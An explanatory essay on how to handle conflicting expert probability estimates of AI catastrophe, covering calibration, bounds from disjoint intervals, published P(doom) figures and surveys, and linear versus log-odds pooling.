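# What to do when expert probability ranges on AI risk contradict each other

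## What an expert's range claims, and when two ranges conflict

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe and when systems capable of causing one will arrive. Many put numbers on their views, and some give a range instead of a single figure. Some of these ranges do not overlap. Anyone who has to act on such advice needs a way to handle the conflict. Statisticians, philosophers and forecasters have proposed several methods, which can give very different answers from the same inputs.

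Statements by two experts in the autumn of 2026 show the gap. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Seoul eleven days later, he called an AI takeover of the world science fiction, arguing that AI improves gradually, field by field, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, in Korean). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the training of AI models from human feedback, told Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that takeover looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals control what happens on Earth, and a person who wanted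 to stop them would do no better than one person trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

Even LeCun and Christiano do not cleanly contradict each other, because LeCun gave no percentage or deadline, while Christiano's figure covers twelve months and goes up if developers race ahead without precautions. Comparing methods requires experts who answer exactly the same question, so invented experts are better for this purpose.

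In the catastrophe example, expert A puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1%, with a range of 0.5–2%. Expert B puts it at 50%, with a range of 30–70%. Both are forecasting the same outcome by the same deadline. In the date example, two other experts forecast the year in which AI first reaches an agreed level of ability. Expert C is 90% sure it will be in 2028–2032, and expert D is 90% sure it will be in 2040–2060. In both examples the ranges are disjoint, meaning they don't overlap.

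### Credence, odds and calibration

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) start with three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that the world will have eradicated polio by 2030, and ask what a policymaker should make of these credences. Credences can be interpreted as betting prices. If A's credence in a catastrophe is 1%, A regards $1 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. B, whose credence is 50%, regards $50 as a fair price for the same ticket.

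The odds of an event with probability p are p divided by 1 − p. A's odds are 1 to 99 and B's are 1 to 1, so B's odds are 99 times A's. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about −4.6 for A and 0 for B. In percentage points, A's range is 1.5 wide and B's is 40, which makes A seem far more definite. In log odds, the widths are nearly the same, at 1.4 and 1.7. The gap between the ranges is wide on either scale. Going from A's upper end of 2% to B's lower end of 30% multiplies the odds by 21.

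A forecaster is calibrated if the claims they make with 90% confidence come true about 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels of confidence. Judging this takes a long record, because a single forecast cannot establish calibration and can refute it only if the forecaster was completely certain and wrong. A calibrated forecaster may still know little. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as their forecast every morning is calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Two calibrated people can therefore give different probabilities for the same event because one has information the other lacks, although there is a limit to how often they can be far apart.

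A 90% interval is a range that its author is 90% sure contains the true value of a quantity. C's interval is 2028–2032, so C gives all other years combined a 10% chance. D's whole interval lies within those other years, so C gives at most a 10% chance to the interval that D gives 90%. D likewise gives at most a 10% chance to C's interval.

### Three things a range can mean

C and D have given intervals for something that people will eventually observe. If AI reaches the agreed level in 2031, C's interval will have contained the true date and D's will not. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023) argues that intervals work best where the forecaster expects to get access to the true value. Its example is a guess that Alice is 165 cm tall, with a 95% interval of 130 to 190 cm, which can be checked with a tape measure.

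Nobody can ever look up the "right" value of a probability, such as that of an election result from the day before the vote, which is the essay's example. For these cases, the essay recommends giving a range for what some better estimate would be. A forecaster might say that the chance of famine in South Sudan this year is 12%, but that another five hours of work would probably move the figure by six points. Or the forecaster might add a 95% interval of 0–45% for what a panel of superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) would say. Read this way, B's 30–70% is a guess about where B's own view, or a better-informed one, would end up. Some people instead mean a range for an underlying chance, such as the unknown bias of a coin. *Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) covers both readings by defining the uncertain number as the one you would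 adopt as your probability if you knew it.

Some people also give a range because they decline to be more precise. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, noted that almost everyone who works on measuring beliefs admits some unease about always asking for the next decimal. Such a person may hold that the evidence supports every probability from 30% to 70% and favours none of them. Their belief is then a set of probabilities, with no weights and no "best guess" in the middle. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss groups in the same terms. If one member says 20% and another 40%, the group's opinion might be the whole interval from 20% to 40%. Nau's *Decision analysis with indeterminate probabilities* takes an intermediate position, letting people attach confidence weights to their lower and upper probabilities.

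A bare "30–70%" does not reveal which of these B has in mind, and the difference matters as soon as B has to bet.

### A spread over a probability, and a single bet

Suppose B's range is a spread over an underlying chance, with weight ¼ on 30%, ½ on 50% and ¼ on 70%. The ticket, which pays $100 if the event happens, is worth $30 on average if the chance is 30%, $50 if it is 50% and $70 if it is 70%. B should therefore pay ¼ × $30 + ½ × $50 + ¼ × $70 = $50 for it. Someone certain that the chance is 50% would pay the same, because the price of a single bet depends only on the mean of the spread.

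Howard thinks logical consistency requires this, and Kyburg (1987), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, states the constraint that a first-order probability must equal the expectation of the second-order one. Pearl (1987), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, goes further and argues that probabilities of probabilities add nothing to the analysis of uncertainty, because the model that produced the figure already contains the information about the figure's accuracy.

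Under this rule, if A thinks 0.5%, 1% and 2% are possible, with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, the mean is 1.125%, so A's betting figure should be slightly above the middle value. The correction can be large when the spread is wider and more lopsided. To keep the arithmetic simple, 1% and 50% stand for the figures at which A and B would bet after any such correction.

The collapse to the mean has two limits, and the first arises when events repeat. As Howard points out, anyone who is not absolutely sure that a coin is fair must raise the probability of heads after seeing a head. With the weights above, B would raise the probability of a second, similar event from 50% to 54% after seeing the first one happen, while a person certain of 50% would not move. Howard also gives the example of nuclear power, where the failure of one plant can significantly raise the probability that another in the same group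 will fail. An existential catastrophe does not repeat, but forecasters do see smaller incidents and new research results, and the spread indicates how far a forecaster expects to move in response.

The other limit concerns the decision rule. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) shows that people who maximise expected value behave as if they relied on one averaged model, however unsure they are which model is right. This result generally fails for rules that are not plain averages, such as judging a policy by its results in the worst 5% of cases. It also doesn't apply to a person who holds a set of probabilities without weights, because averaging them requires weights.

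### What disjoint intervals prove

A firmer argument is possible when the ranges are for dates. Suppose n experts each give an interval for the same date, and each interval has probability α of missing the true date (0.1 for calibrated 90% intervals). On average, nα of the intervals miss. This holds even if the experts copy from each other, because the expected number of misses is the sum of the individual miss probabilities, whether or not the misses are independent.

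Now suppose that all n intervals are disjoint. The true date can lie in at most one of them, so at least n − 1 have missed. If M reaches n − 1 with probability q, those cases contribute at least q(n − 1) to its average. The average is nα, so q can be at most nα/(n − 1), by Markov's inequality. For two 90% intervals the bound is 0.2/1, or 20%, and for three it is 0.3/2, or 15%. As n grows, the bound falls towards 10% but never below it, because the assumptions so far allow all the experts to be wrong together one time in ten.

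Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, prove a more general result for any collection of sets with a guaranteed error rate. They keep only the points that more than a chosen fraction of the sets contain, and bound the chance that the merged set misses the truth. If a point must lie in at least two of the sets to be kept, merging disjoint intervals gives an empty set. An empty set always misses, so the bound on its chance of missing must be at least 1, which gives the earlier bound again.

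The 90% intervals of two calibrated experts would rarely be disjoint anywhere near 20% of the time. To reach that rate, C and D would each have to miss one time in ten, never together, and every miss would have to leave a gap between their intervals. Gasparin and Ramdas almost never saw an empty majority set in their simulations. If two experts have independent, normally distributed errors and intervals of equal width, their 90% intervals are disjoint about 2% of the time. If they share much of their evidence, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure drops to 0.1%. With independent errors and intervals as unequal as C's and D's (4 years and 20), it is about 5%, and midpoints at least 20 years apart, as theirs are, would occur about once in 800 cases. The 20% figure doesn't depend on normally distributed errors, but these smaller figures do, and they deserve little trust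 because errors in forecasts of new technology probably have much fatter tails than the normal curve.

So the disjoint intervals from C and D are some evidence of miscalibration, but not proof. At least one of the two experts has missed, but a calibrated expert misses one time in ten, and this may be one of those times. The overlap test also doesn't show which expert missed. Arrival in 2030 would mean that D missed, arrival in 2050 that C did, and arrival in 2036 that both did. The 20% is the maximum chance that two calibrated experts would give disjoint intervals. It is not the chance that both experts are calibrated given that their intervals are disjoint, which depends on how common miscalibration already was among such experts.

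How the pair was chosen matters just as much, because the bound applies to two experts chosen before anyone saw their answers. Twenty calibrated experts with independent normal errors and equally wide intervals form 190 pairs, and at 2% per pair, nearly four pairs should be disjoint on average. The highest and lowest experts will have disjoint intervals about seven times in ten, even though everyone is calibrated. Journalists and debate organisers tend to pick such pairs, and LeCun and Christiano appear at the top of this section because they are far apart.

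### Why the bound does not carry over to A and B

The same argument does not show that A or B has probably made a mistake in the catastrophe example, because it works only if there is a true value that at most one range can contain. The catastrophe will either happen or not, and neither outcome is a number between 0.5% and 2% or between 30% and 70%.

If the world has an objective chance of catastrophe, that chance could serve as the true value. Then at most one range contains it, and the bound holds if A and B each meant a 90% interval for it. But nobody could ever check which of them was right, and much of what the experts are unsure about, such as how hard it is to control a very capable system, looks more like an unknown fact than like the bias of a coin. If each range is instead a guess at the probability its expert would give after more thought, the two ranges have different targets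 and both can be right. They conflict only if A and B agree on a common target, such as the median of a named panel after a year of study. And if the ranges are sets of probabilities, there is no error rate α to put into the formula.

A and B still disagree, and they would bet differently. If the $100 ticket could be redeemed after a catastrophe, A would gladly sell it and B would gladly buy it at $10, or at any price between $2 and $30, even if each used the least favourable figure in their own range. The outcome will also be evidence about who was closer, but a catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than its absence. B gave a catastrophe 50 times the probability that A did. A gave no catastrophe a probability of 99% and B gave it 50%, a ratio of only about 2 to 1, so one deadline passing without a catastrophe would barely count against B.

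There is no true value to check the ranges against, so people defend different responses to a conflict like this. The most common is to pool the numbers into one with some kind of average, though Elkin and Pettigrew warn that no single pooling rule works for every occasion. Bayesian statisticians prefer to treat the experts' figures as data and update a prior on them, as they would with readings from two imperfect instruments. Others take the conflict as a reason to find out which expert is badly calibrated and give that expert less weight. People who trust neither expert enough to do any of this widen their own range until it covers both experts' ranges, or decline to give a number.

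## The published AI estimates and how many answer the same question

Experts A and B agreed on an outcome and a deadline before giving their figures, but real experts seldom do. Their estimates circulate as "P(doom)", an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term has no fixed definition of doom and no fixed deadline. Some people use it for the overall probability, while others use it for the probability if somebody builds superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human. It helps to check that two published figures share the same outcome, deadline and conditions before averaging them or deciding that one of the experts must be wrong.

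### Figures from named people

LeCun gave no percentage in the autumn of 2026, but a press report from April 2024 lists his estimate as below 0.01%, with the note that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. The estimate of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is above 95%. His figure is conditional on someone building superhuman AI, as the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, indicates.

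Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That phrase could cover a lasting dictatorship as well as extinction. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, was more specific in September 2026, when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

People tend to drop the conditions when they repeat a figure. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, with no time horizon. In a post on X in October 2026, Irving made the 50% conditional on someone creating superintelligence. A person who accepts his figure, gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving and sees no risk without it would put the overall risk at 25%.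 Klainerman also relays a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

Christiano has given several figures for several outcomes. In April 2023 he put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on an AI takeover. In September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Two months later he gave Patel the figure of roughly 10% over one year.

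### Surveys and panels

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in October 2023. It invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

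Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions adopt the viewpoint of people who already fear an existential catastrophe. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the median is too high. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but this can't show what the people who didn't respond think.

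Two newer surveys are hard to compare with these numbers. According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a University College London team surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers and concluded that they were not especially concerned about an existential threat. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Neither finding implies a particular probability. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% may want a slowdown because 2% is far too high for an outcome that bad, while another who puts it at 5% may still be more concerned about privacy.

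The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, asks more tightly defined questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, as well as the general public. The panel also includes policy researchers and superforecasters, and many panellists write out their reasons. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results. A catastrophe, for this panel, means that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by the end of it. The panellists estimated the probability that AI directly causes one, in two scenarios:

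- If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. The median expert gives a catastrophe 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100.
- If progress is rapid, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gives 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts in 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 types of risk. Experts rated only the types they knew about, spreading 100 points for each across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts' mean probability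 of catastrophic harm by September 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 types.

The table below lists these figures and adds one row from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A dash marks a missing date, deadline or condition. Figures from LEAP and the tournament are medians.

| Source | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Apr 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | – | – | below 0.01% |
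| Yudkowsky | – | Everyone dies | – | Someone builds superintelligence | above 95% |
| Amodei | Sep 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | – | – | 25% |
| Hubinger | Sep 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | – | above 10% |
| Irving | Oct 2026 | Extinction | – | Someone creates superintelligence | about 50% |
| Marcus Williams | Sep 2026 | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
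| Christiano | Apr 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI | about 50% |
| Christiano | Apr 2023 | AI takeover | – | Someone builds powerful AI | about 20% |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | AI takeover | One year | – | nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI Impacts survey | Oct 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | – | – | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
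| AI Impacts survey | Oct 2023 | The same | 100 years | – | median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI Impacts survey | Oct 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | – | – | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | – | superforecasters 2.1%, experts 12% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | 2% |
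| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | The same | 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 10% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | – | 62% |
| Delphi experts | Sep–Nov 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | Sep 2030 | Business as usual | mean 21.5% |

Only two rows from different sources, Yudkowsky's (above 95%) and Irving's (about 50%), match on outcome, deadline and condition, so these estimates do conflict. Among the surveys and panels, LEAP and the tournament match most closely, sharing an outcome and a deadline but not a condition.

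### Dates for advanced AI

Forecast dates also vary because "advanced AI" can mean many things. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation.

More recent forecasts use still other milestones. In November 2026, many people reconsidered their dates after a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several of these updates. Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030, although Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain.

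| Source | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 50% by 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2164 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
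| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI in 2030 looks most like the "rapid" scenario | on average, they expect 23% of panellists to say so |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | expected by 2030 |

The two dates from 2023 are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperform humans at every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but researchers in the same survey put it 69 years later. Perhaps people who think about occupations picture whole jobs, such as a surgeon's or a judge's, while people who think about tasks picture a list of separate skills. The 69-year gap is more than three times the 20 years between the midpoints of C's and D's intervals, so their whole conflict could arise without any difference of opinion if an interviewer asked C about tasks and D about occupations.

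The date of the forecast matters too. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. Given a shift that large in one year, three-year-old answers are weak evidence of what the same researchers would say now. Any difference between those answers and a November 2026 forecast could reflect the passage of time as well as disagreement.

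LEAP's 23% is not a probability of rapid progress, because the panellists were predicting each other's later answers. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported it as one and corrected the wording after readers objected (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*). If the chance of rapid progress were 23% and the chance of slow progress 77%, LEAP's catastrophe figures of 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress would combine into an overall risk of 3.8%. But nobody on the panel gave those weights, and progress could also fall between the two scenarios.

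### How far the question moves the figure

Odds give a common scale for comparing these effects. A's and B's odds differ by a factor of 99, so a change of question that multiplies the odds by 10 accounts for half the gap in log odds.

Estimates can differ widely because they are for different outcomes. Christiano's two figures from 2023 differ by a factor of 4 in odds, because one is for an AI takeover and the other also includes other ways of ruining the future. In LEAP, the median expert gives a 62% chance by 2050 to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year is 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The odds of the smaller event are about 160 times higher than the slow-progress figure and 31 times higher than the rapid-progress one. Someone who calls both outcomes an "AI catastrophe" could cite the same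 panel as evidence that experts are alarmed or that they are calm.

A deadline affects an estimate most when it is short. If progress is rapid, LEAP's median estimate rises from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100, an 11-fold increase in the odds. If progress is slow, the odds increase 25-fold. But in the AI Impacts survey, adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median at 5% and lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Either the researchers expected nearly all of the risk to fall within the century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

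Two people can also seem to agree when their estimates are quoted without a time period. Hubinger and Christiano both gave a figure close to 10%, but Hubinger's covered ten years and Christiano's covered one. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, while 10% every year would come to about 65% over ten years. Neither man claimed that the risk is spread evenly, but their similar figures are still not evidence that they agree. They were also estimating different outcomes, since an AI takeover need not kill everyone.

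The conditions attached to an estimate have a smaller but still substantial effect. LEAP's figure for 2100 is 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, a factor of 5.4 in odds. The gap between superforecasters and experts in the tournament row is about the same size, so an unstated assumption about progress could be mistaken for a difference between two kinds of forecaster. The median LEAP expert also attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

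Changing both the deadline and the condition can shift an estimate by more than the gap between A and B. The median LEAP expert gives a probability of 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow and 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid. The odds differ by a factor of 139, although the same panel gave both estimates for the same outcome in the same month.

Wording can change estimates even when the meaning barely changes. AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to happen because humans couldn't control the systems. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. Naming a way for the disaster to happen probably made it easier to imagine. The twofold difference gives some idea of how much such answers can vary even when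 people don't disagree about AI.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. But the organisers had added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to the question, and people ticked ranges instead of writing a number. The audience had also chosen to attend, and AI had advanced for over two years between the surveys. Any of these could account for some of the difference, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the wording from the others.

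### A conflict between two panels, worked through

The Delphi study and LEAP seem to contradict each other. LEAP's median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives 0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16% by 2031. This is approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the experts' own products.

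Experts in the Delphi study put the probability of catastrophic harm by September 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities alone, such as deception, weapons design and cyber-offence, and at 21.0% from people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. For physical harm, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, 20,000 times LEAP's threshold of 50. For financial loss, both used a threshold of $100 billion. A disaster that kills a million people cannot be more likely than one that kills at least 50, yet the Delphi figures are higher than LEAP's, even though their deadline is earlier.

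Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks into one figure, because they never asked for a joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, as the researchers told MIT Sloan. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If all 18 risk types that reached 10% had exactly that probability and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, which would make the contradiction worse. The only safe conclusion is that the chance is at least 21.5%, the highest single figure, which is still above 16%.

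Sampling error does not remove the conflict either. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities is 16.9% to 26.4%, entirely above LEAP's estimate of 15.5%. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks is 15.1% to 27.5%, which barely includes LEAP's estimate.

The Delphi scale counts catastrophic harm in any one of ten areas, some of which aren't measured in deaths or money. Global democratic collapse and a total surveillance state both count, though either could happen without an event that LEAP would count. This difference probably explains much of the 18.0% that the experts gave to AI concentrating power in a few hands. It is a less convincing explanation for the estimates on weapons and cyberattacks, which do most of their harm by killing people or costing money.

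LEAP also asked about an event, while the Delphi experts judged harm over five years. Small losses can add up to more than $100 billion without coming from a single event. One Delphi expert doubted that cost-effective precautions could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years.

LEAP's cybercrime forecasts illustrate the same point. Even with slow progress, the median expert expects losses reported to the FBI to be $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Linear interpolation between those years gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026–2030. If AI caused three-fifths of that total, its share would exceed the Delphi study's financial threshold for a catastrophe, but LEAP might still record no harm event.

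Saeri and colleagues report means, while LEAP reports medians. A few very high answers can raise a mean but barely change a median. If the Delphi mean of 21.5% is more than 1.4 times the Delphi median, that median is below LEAP's 15.5%. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was 3.2 times the median, and the same ratio would put the Delphi median below 7%. The Delphi answers may be less skewed than that, but some skew is likely because the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The data are public, so anyone can settle this part of the question by computing the medians.

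The Delphi experts gave their main figures on the assumption that nobody takes additional precautions against AI risks, whereas LEAP's 62% has no such condition. When the Delphi experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, their figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%. Someone who accepted both dangerous-capabilities figures and thought the scenario without new precautions 37% likely would arrive at an overall probability of 15.5%.

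The effect of who answered is harder to measure. The Delphi experts were specialists in AI risk, some had put themselves forward, and each rated only the risks in their own field, which may be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. For LEAP's harm event, however, the superforecasters gave 70%, the experts 62% and the general public 35%. Multiplying the superforecasters' 70% by the same one-in-four chance by 2031 gives 17.5%, so replacing LEAP's experts with its superforecasters would narrow the gap slightly. LEAP has no figure for people recruited as the Delphi experts were.

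The definitions, the use of means or the assumption about precautions could each explain the contradiction on its own. That does not show that the panels agree, because with so much room for adjustment almost any two figures could be made consistent. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting platforms and find them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude", but 2% and 20% would also be consistent by that standard. To find out whether the panels disagree, someone would have to put LEAP's question to the Delphi experts, or ask them about deaths alone.

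### The disagreements that survive

The clearest remaining disagreement is within the AI Impacts survey. The 1,321 researchers answered a question with the same wording in the same month, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A's 1% and B's 50% are both in that range. Some researchers may have interpreted "severe disempowerment" more broadly than others, and the question had no deadline. But adding a 100-year deadline hardly changed the average. If differences in interpretation multiply the odds by 4, as the choice of outcome did for Christiano, they could raise an estimate from 5% to 17%, but not to 70%.

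LeCun and Yudkowsky would also still disagree if both assumed that someone builds superintelligence. Their stated odds differ by a factor of at least 190,000. If LeCun accepted Yudkowsky's 95% for a world with superintelligence, he could keep the overall risk below 0.01% only by giving superintelligence itself a chance of about one in 10,000. But he argues that AI will develop gradually and field by field, which does not require progress to stop before superintelligence. So the two must disagree about what very capable systems would do, or about how much chance people would have to correct them.

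Panellists answering a fixed question gave similar reasons for their differences. In LEAP, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident that such warnings would come in time. In the Delphi study, some experts doubted that current kinds of AI could have goals of their own. Others thought AI goals were unlikely to conflict with human ones, but that a conflict could be "rapidly catastrophic". The experts read each other's reasons between rounds, but their views on catastrophic outcomes remained far apart.

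## Averaging probabilities or averaging log odds

An estimate of "1% or 50%" is little help to a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety. It usually wants one probability, so that it can weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it might prevent. Pooling produces one by combining the experts' figures with a formula, normally some kind of average. The main argument for averaging is that experts err in different directions, so their errors partly cancel.

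Averaging helps even when everyone errs in the same direction. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three people who guess the weight of a 91 kg marrow at 100, 94 and 93 kg. The average guess of 95.7 kg has a squared error of 21.8, while the three individual squared errors average 31.3. The difference always equals the variance of the guesses. Someone who can't tell good guessers from bad ones therefore does better, on average, by using the mean than by picking a guesser at random. The mean can still be less accurate than the best guess, and here two of the three guesses were closer to 91 kg.

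### Three answers from the same two experts

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that add up to one, the pool is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂.

Averaging A's 1% and B's 50% with equal weights gives 25.5%. Equal weights make sense here because neither expert has a track record that would justify giving them more weight.

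The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one. For a yes-or-no event and equal weights, it is

√(p₁p₂) / (√(p₁p₂) + √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))).

For A and B this comes to 0.0707 / (0.0707 + 0.7036), or 9.1%. Averaging the log odds is quicker. A's are −4.6 and B's are 0, so the average is −2.3, which corresponds to the same 9.1%.

The two rules differ because they find the midpoint on different scales. Averaging the probabilities gives 25.5%, which is the same number of percentage points from each expert's estimate. Averaging the log odds gives 9.1%, which corresponds to odds about ten times A's and a tenth of B's. For these two experts, averaging log odds has the same effect as averaging their probabilities with 83% of the weight on A, about five times the weight on B.

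Many forecasters then extremise the pooled probability, which means moving it further from 50%. They usually do this by multiplying the pooled log odds by a number above one. With a factor of 1.5, the log odds go from −2.3 to −3.4 and the probability drops from 9.1% to 3.1%. A linear pool would give 3.1% only if A had 96% of the weight. The highest of the three answers is eight times the lowest, although all three come from the same expert estimates.

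### What would make each answer right

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive when each formula gives exactly the correct probability. Averaging probabilities is correct when each expert describes a different case and only one of the cases applies. Suppose A gives 1% assuming that AI systems will remain tools, B gives 50% assuming that they will develop goals of their own, and a listener finds the two assumptions equally likely. The listener's probability of catastrophe is then ½ × 1% + ½ × 50%, or 25.5%.

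A different formula is correct if A and B started from the same prior probability and then each saw independent evidence. In that case their odds multiply, with a correction so that the prior counts only once. If o₁ and o₂ are the experts' odds and π is the prior, the combined odds are

o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π.

The answer depends heavily on π:

- If both started at 50%, B has learned nothing on balance. A's evidence stands alone, and the answer is 1%.
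- If both started at 10%, A's evidence has divided the odds by 11 and B's has multiplied them by 9. Together they give 8.3%.
- If both started at 1%, A has learned nothing on balance, and the answer is B's 50%.

Averaging log odds is correct in more specialised circumstances. It is correct, for example, if both experts started at 50%, saw independent evidence, and each reported twice the log odds that their evidence supported. Adding the log odds and dividing by two then undoes the exaggeration. If they had overstated the log odds by a third instead of doubling them, the average would need to be extremised by a factor of 1.5. In the doubling case, 3.1% can be exactly right for A and B, but only because B has no evidence either way, and 3.1% is A's estimate with the exaggeration removed.

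Averaging log odds also works if each expert's log odds are the correct ones plus random noise, because averaging reduces the noise. The average then needs no exaggeration.

### When to extremise

When experts all give the same probability, both averages return it, even if the experts' combined evidence supports a higher one. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) uses the example of a panel of climate experts who all give an event a probability of 90%. If they all relied on the same information, the panel's figure should also be 90%. But if each started from a much lower probability and raised it because of private evidence, their combined evidence supports a figure above 90%. For example, suppose two experts start at 50% and reach 90% on independent evidence. Each has odds of 9 to 1, and multiplying those odds gives 81 to 1, or 98.8%, while both averages give 90%.

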